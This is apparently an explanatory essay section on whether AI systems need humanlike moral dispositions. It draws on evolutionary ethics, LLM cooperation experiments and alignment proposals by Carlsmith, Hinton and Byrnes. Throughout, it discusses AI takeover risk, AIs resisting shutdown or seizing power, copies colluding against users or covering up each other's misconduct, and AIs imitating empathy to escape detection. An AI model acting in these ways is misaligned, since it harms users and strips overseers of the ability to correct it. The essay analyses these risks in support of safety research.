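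Some readers replied that kindness appears often in nature, so "contingent" would be a fairer word than "unnatural". One reasonably asked for a direct argument that the outcome is so sensitive to small details. Another pointed out that designers who understood the drives behind human kindness could adapt them for an AI without rerunning evolution. Adapting those drives may be a promising line of research, but it gives no reason to expect AIs to become kind by themselves.

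Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks it is plausible that AIs would be a little kind. In an exchange with Soares, he asked what share of its resources an AI would devote to giving weaker beings what they want. He estimated that humans would devote well over a millionth, and saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Giving up such a small share would hardly hold an AI back, so selection would do little to remove this kindness. Developers also train AIs to please and imitate people, which might produce some kindness.

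Soares agrees that a trillionth, spent in exactly the right way, might give people a good future. But he thinks most of the many ways to satisfy a weak creature's preferences would turn out badly. For instance, an AI might grant people wishes that only the most careful could use safely.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI would care nothing about people. It doesn't show that people would be safe, because an AI could care about them a little and still harm them, just as many people care a little about cows and still eat them. Christiano didn't claim otherwise. In the same exchange, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

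### Selection and competition among AIs

Competition might also remove whatever kindness AIs started with. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AIs because they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it. AIs vary, some variants survive and spread better than others, and new versions inherit features from old ones. Hendrycks argues that selection usually favors selfishness. The main exceptions are help for relatives and for partners who can return it, and he doesn't expect either to apply once AIs far surpass humans.

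The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that AI development is a poor example of natural selection. Engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change, borrow ideas from rival systems and redesign large parts at once. Boudry and Friederich compare this to breeding domestic animals, where the "fittest" animal may be the most docile. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs that went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision could evolve dangerous forms of selfishness.

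This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it also weakens the hope that AIs will develop morals by themselves. As long as people control the selection, AIs acquire the dispositions people select for, which could include being good at seeming obedient. If people lose control, the AIs that spread most might not treat humans well.

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge was more hopeful about competition. He pointed out that harsh competition produced human kindness, because a group that cooperates can beat individuals who don't. Other animals also show affection and curiosity, so he thinks competing AIs may evolve values that people would recognise. His account of where morals come from is close to Curry's, though he seems to have reached it independently.

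Millidge argues that to develop cooperative morals, AI agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, good communication, and memories long enough for reputations to matter. A coalition might restrain an AI that is stronger than any one rival but weaker than all of them together.

To develop cooperative morals by themselves, agents must also be unable to calculate the consequences of every choice. On Millidge's account, a rule such as "do not steal" is a shortcut for agents that can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. An AI that could work this out wouldn't need the rule, and would cooperate only as a means to its own goals. AIs that could read each other's thoughts might not need rules against deception either.

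One reader of the talk objected that machines could develop trust and even affection among themselves without extending either to humans. This seems right, because Millidge's conditions could all hold between AIs while humans, who are slower and perhaps much weaker, met few of them.

### What language models inherit, and what experiments show

The agents in these arguments mostly start without morals, but large language models learn from human writing, which is full of moral judgements. Millidge thinks this gives them a good grasp of ideas such as kindness, duty and justice. A model could therefore inherit the results of human evolution without going through the selection that produced them. That is better than starting without morals, but understanding a moral code doesn't guarantee acting on it. And if being kind later puts the model at a disadvantage, the argument from cooperation gives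 no reason to expect it to stay kind.

This inheritance also makes experiments harder to interpret. When LLM agents (language models that take actions to complete tasks) cooperate, they may have worked out that cooperating benefits them, or they may be following patterns in human writing.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, put eight LLM agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer world, where they could gather plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and reproduce. Two agents were designed to care only about themselves, two about their kin, two about anyone who reciprocated, and two about everyone. Zhou and colleagues cite Curry's theory but took the four types from the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle of moral concern. They counted the runs in which each type still had a living member at step 80.

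| Setting | Runs | Everyone | Reciprocators | Kin | Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Selfish agents did worst overall, and when food was scarce they sometimes attacked each other. Agents that cared about everyone survived every run in which types were hidden, since they didn't have to judge who deserved help. But most settings had only four runs, so a difference of one run means little.

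The experiment also doesn't show agents developing morals. The researchers assigned each agent its type in a prompt, and offspring inherited their parents' type unchanged. It tests which dispositions survive in a world where agents get hungry and hunt better together. A powerful AI might not need people the way these agents need each other.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without giving them a moral type. They ran ten trials for each condition. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini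 defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

The models' written reasoning was largely self-interested and rarely showed concern for the players' joint welfare. Many reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice. Suppose the similarity score s is the chance of this. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating earns 3s on average and defecting earns s + 5(1 − s), so cooperation is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. However, the models were not very careful about what the score meant. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the score even when the prompt said it came from random coin tosses or die rolls.

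This cooperation looks instrumental and seems to depend on how similar the agents are. An AI that reasoned this way might cooperate with its copies but defect against a human, because it would have less reason to expect the human's choices to match its own. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

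## Do AI agents need moral dispositions like ours?

The answer depends on what an AI would need such dispositions for:

1. **To cooperate at all.** It almost certainly doesn't need them for this, because self-interest and good enforcement can do the job.
2. **To keep cooperating when defecting would pay.** It needs some motive besides self-interest, though perhaps not a humanlike one.
3. **To be safe for people.** Some human dispositions would help, but others would make a powerful AI more dangerous.

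### What could replace guilt and gratitude

If a moral feeling matters only for its function, other mechanisms can serve that function. A contract that releases payment on delivery can replace gratitude, and a deposit that cheaters lose can replace guilt. Two AIs that could check each other's code might not need trust. People already rely on contracts and deposits like these when they deal with strangers.

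The substitutes for guilt work badly when cheating is hard to detect. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so the expected penalty has to be at least 2 to deter it. If monitors catch only a share q of defectors, the fine has to be at least 2/q, which is 4 if they catch half, 20 if they catch one in ten, and 200 if they catch one in a hundred. Guilt that feels as bad as losing 2 is enough at any rate of detection, because defectors always know what they did.

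An internal motive such as guilt therefore becomes more valuable as AIs get better at avoiding detection, but it still has to be strong enough. If defecting earned 10, guilt would have to reduce that payoff by at least 7.

### Empathy and psychopathy

Hutchins built his hopeful argument on self-interested agents, but he also recognizes the limits of self-interest. It can explain why people set up a police force and obey the law to avoid arrest, but not why someone dies for their country or becomes a social worker instead of running a hedge fund. He compares a purely self-interested cooperator to a psychopath, who will betray a friend as soon as it seems profitable. He expects an AI trained to cooperate only out of self-interest to behave the same way.

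People with psychopathy often understand what others feel but don't care about it. A language model might likewise describe distress accurately without caring about the person who feels it. Hutchins points out that this skill would make an uncaring AI better at manipulating people.

One remedy is to build empathy into an AI's goals. Hutchins worries that it wouldn't last, because agents that lost their empathy through mutation or hacking could outcompete those that kept it. Most humans have kept theirs, though, and he suggests this is because people punish those who lack it. This may not work for AIs, since an AI that imitated empathy well enough would escape punishment. Developers who choose which models to copy could select for empathy, but they too would have to distinguish real empathy from an imitation.

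Hutchins also asks whether empathy is worth having. He cites Paul Bloom, the psychologist who criticised Curry's paper and whose book *Against Empathy* argues that emotional reactions are a poor basis for hard moral decisions. For instance, people give more readily when they see a picture of one starving child than when they hear that a million are starving. This is a good reason not to let empathy decide whom an AI helps, but it doesn't justify building an AI without concern for others. Bloom himself favors compassion guided by reason.

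Warm language is weak evidence of such concern. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 conversations between two people. It scored each turn for moral language and politeness, and measured how closely each reply matched the previous turn in vocabulary, style, courtesy and emotional tone. ChatGPT used more moral and emotional language than its users, while the two people in a human pair used about equal amounts. Matching settled at a steady level between humans but kept declining between people and ChatGPT. Hedges and apologies predicted closer matching when a human used them (a coefficient of +0.30) but looser matching when ChatGPT did (−0.47).

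Mitiaeva and Xiao conclude that ChatGPT reproduces the outward signs of cooperation without the underlying mutual adjustment. Their data support this only weakly. The human pairs chatted about topics they had been given reading on, whereas ChatGPT's users brought their own requests, and a good answer needn't resemble the request. The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 Mini. Still, the results give evaluators a reason not to treat courtesy as a sign of cooperation.

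### Does a conscience have to be human?

An AI might avoid defecting for reasons nothing like human guilt. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, argues that AIs with alien motives could still follow instructions safely where it matters. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that training will give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives. They think a superintelligent AI would take over the world to satisfy those drives, with results worthless to people.

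Carlsmith accepts that even slightly wrong values could be disastrous in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to "go rogue" in ways such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such an AI has to judge actions correctly, but it doesn't have to want the same future as people do. For example, an AI with a firm rule against lying would refuse to lie now, even if that meant it would tell five lies later.

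Carlsmith argues that an AI will go rogue only if its ambition for power outweighs three things: its satisfaction with the best permitted option, its aversion to the forbidden methods, and its aversion to failing. The aversion to forbidden methods has the same function as a conscience. In the game above, it would have to outweigh the gain from defecting, but it wouldn't have to feel or work like guilt.

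This leaves two serious difficulties. An AI told to make money within the law will find the law an obstacle, and a capable one may discover harmful methods that its rules don't cover. Strange motives are also harder to predict in new situations. Carlsmith concedes this, and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than humans. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, especially if people also restrict their opportunities to go rogue. A humanlike conscience would help, because people could predict it better, but it may not be necessary.

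Carlsmith's argument also suggests a risk in giving AIs strong moral convictions. He thinks even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would have reason to take over to achieve them. If it did, and its convictions turned out to be slightly wrong, people could no longer correct it.

### Proposals to make AI care

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, proposed at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that developers give AIs a human disposition, "maternal instincts". He expects any smart agent to try to stay alive and gain control, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He doesn't think today's AIs have this instinct. In September 2026 he said their main concern was to achieve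 whatever goal people gave them, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

Hinton argues that a caring AI would keep its instinct to care even if it could rewrite its own code. He compares it to human mothers, most of whom, he says, would never switch off their maternal instincts, even to make life easier (Zhao, 2025). He seems right, because an AI that cared about people could foresee that it would treat them worse if it stopped caring. But an AI with a slightly faulty instinct would have the same kind of reason to preserve the fault.

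At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called Hinton's proposal "the wrong way to frame it". ABC17 News reported that she wants AI to preserve human dignity and agency instead. Her concern is reasonable, since a baby can get its mother to feed it but has no say in where they live. An AI mother might keep people safe by overruling them. Parents also put their own children first, and an AI with millions of users can't do that for every one of them.

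Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has worked out in more detail which human drives to copy. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines an AI that learns from rewards, much as a brain does, except that programmers define the rewards. He would include sympathy, which rewards the AI when people feel good, and a desire for approval, which rewards it when people think well of it. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

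Neither of the drives he would include, sympathy and a desire for approval, is safe by itself. An AI with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables and drug them into bliss, and one that only wanted approval might brainwash people into adoring it. Sympathy must also extend to the right beings, because an AI could leave people out or waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Byrnes hopes that the desire for approval can develop into pride in being honest and helpful. He long wondered whether such pride depends on some chance of getting caught, since a vastly more powerful AI would face almost none. His own honesty seems to depend on more than that. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them when he is confident that he's right. He concludes that virtue can survive extreme inequality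 of power, though not automatically. One person's introspection is weak evidence for this, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would produce good motives.

In another essay, Carlsmith describes a niceness that would avoid the overprotective mother's mistake. A nice agent gives other people's preferences some weight for their own sake, even when it is strong enough to ignore them. He imagines a kind, law-abiding sect whose members spend their money on paperclips. A nice neighbor might find this pointless but would still leave their paperclips alone. Leaving them alone is closer to respect for property than to parental love, so an AI may need more than one of Curry's seven kinds of morality.

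### Which of the seven would help?

The table applies Curry's list to an AI that serves many people. The entries are inferences from the theory, and no experiment has tested them.

| Moral domain | How it could help | How it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Family values | Caring for people who can't repay it | Favoring one user, or its own copies |
| Group loyalty | Being a reliable teammate and keeping to shared conventions | Siding with other AIs, or covering up their misconduct |
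| Reciprocity | Keeping promises | Taking revenge, or neglecting people with nothing to offer |
| Bravery | Reporting a serious danger under pressure | Gambling with other people's lives, or resisting shutdown for a cause |
| Respect | Accepting correction | Obeying whoever is strongest |
| Fairness | Treating users with equal claims equally | Giving larger shares to people with more bargaining power |
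| Property rights | Leaving people's money, files and homes alone | Defending its own hardware against its operators |

Respect for people's property looks like the safest disposition to copy, provided that the AI doesn't claim property of its own. Group loyalty looks like one of the riskiest. People can disobey a bad order or report a colleague, but if an AI were loyal to its copies, millions of them could help each other do wrong.

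Human deference would be useful in an AI only if developers changed how it works, because a faithful copy would last only while people were stronger than the AI. A safe AI would have to keep deferring to people weaker than itself, which the human disposition did not evolve to do.

Developers could try to separate other dispositions in a similar way, for instance by training an AI to keep its promises but not to take revenge when others break theirs. They would also have to add honesty, which is not one of the seven, because anyone who relied on the AI would need it to be honest.

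### Are evolved values the right ones?

The fact that people evolved to hold a value is not a good enough reason to give it to a machine. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish the technical problem of getting an AI to act on chosen values from the problem of choosing them. They think anyone choosing values has to deal with evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the origin of our values to challenge our reasons for holding them.

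They explain the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If natural selection gave us our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct, then we may not have a good reason to hold them either.

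Curry's theory could supply the first half of such an argument, because it explains why people value loyalty or revenge without assuming that they are right to. The second half is more controversial. Some philosophers think that moral truths depend on our attitudes. If so, evolution may have helped determine those truths rather than prevented us from knowing them. An argument that discredits every value also leaves developers with no values to choose. Dale and Saad point out that even deciding to follow "the true moral theory" would rest on a value judgement that the argument had already discredited.

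Debunking arguments against particular values are more useful here. Philosophers have made them against retribution, egoism and favoritism towards our own species. A developer could accept the argument against retribution and still build an AI that keeps its promises. The argument against favoring our own species is more troubling, because it could also weaken the belief that human interests count for more than an AI's.

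Dale and Saad warn that an AI might change its values in response to a debunking argument, whether or not the argument is correct. A moral disposition that depends on the AI finding it justified might therefore be less stable than it looks.

### Aiming for fair agreement

Developers could also aim for decisions that people with different values would accept. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AIs approximate the agreements that everyone affected would freely make because each would benefit. One way to define the ideal agreement is as the one with the largest product of everyone's gains. By this measure, a plan that gives two people gains of 4 each (a product of 16) is chosen over one that gives them 9 and 1 (a product of 9), even though its total gain is smaller.

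Working out the ideal agreement every time would take too many resources, so the AI would choose a method to suit the case. It could follow a rule in ordinary cases, simulate a negotiation in unusual ones, and bring real people together when the situation was new and affected many of them.

Levine and colleagues tested part of this on four models, using 120 easy and 120 hard cases that an AI agent might meet. In one, the AI has to decide whether to open a protected file when the research collaborator who owns it can't be reached. Following the usual rule gave the right answer in the easy cases, but in the hard ones everyone would benefit if the AI broke it. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between,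 with high accuracy and less text than those told to negotiate.

Simulated negotiation scored high partly because the researchers wrote the cases themselves and defined the right answer as the one that such a negotiation would reach. An AI also gets credit in the hard cases for deciding that an absent owner would consent. That is sometimes sensible, but an AI might use the same reasoning to excuse taking something it wanted. A firm refusal of the kind Carlsmith describes would be safer here, though it would rule out some useful exceptions.

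Fair agreement can also reproduce unequal power, because each side's gains are measured against what it would get without a deal. Suppose an AI and a person are dividing 10 units. If neither would get anything without a deal, the product of their gains is largest when each gets 5. If the AI could get 6 by itself and x is its share, the product (x − 6)(10 − x) is largest when the AI gets 8 and the person gets 2. Levine and colleagues rule out coercion, so they could reply that an AI's power to take the 6 by force shouldn't count. But then someone has to decide before the bargaining which advantages count. The AI would also need a motive to keep the agreement, since it could work out what everyone would accept and then do something else.
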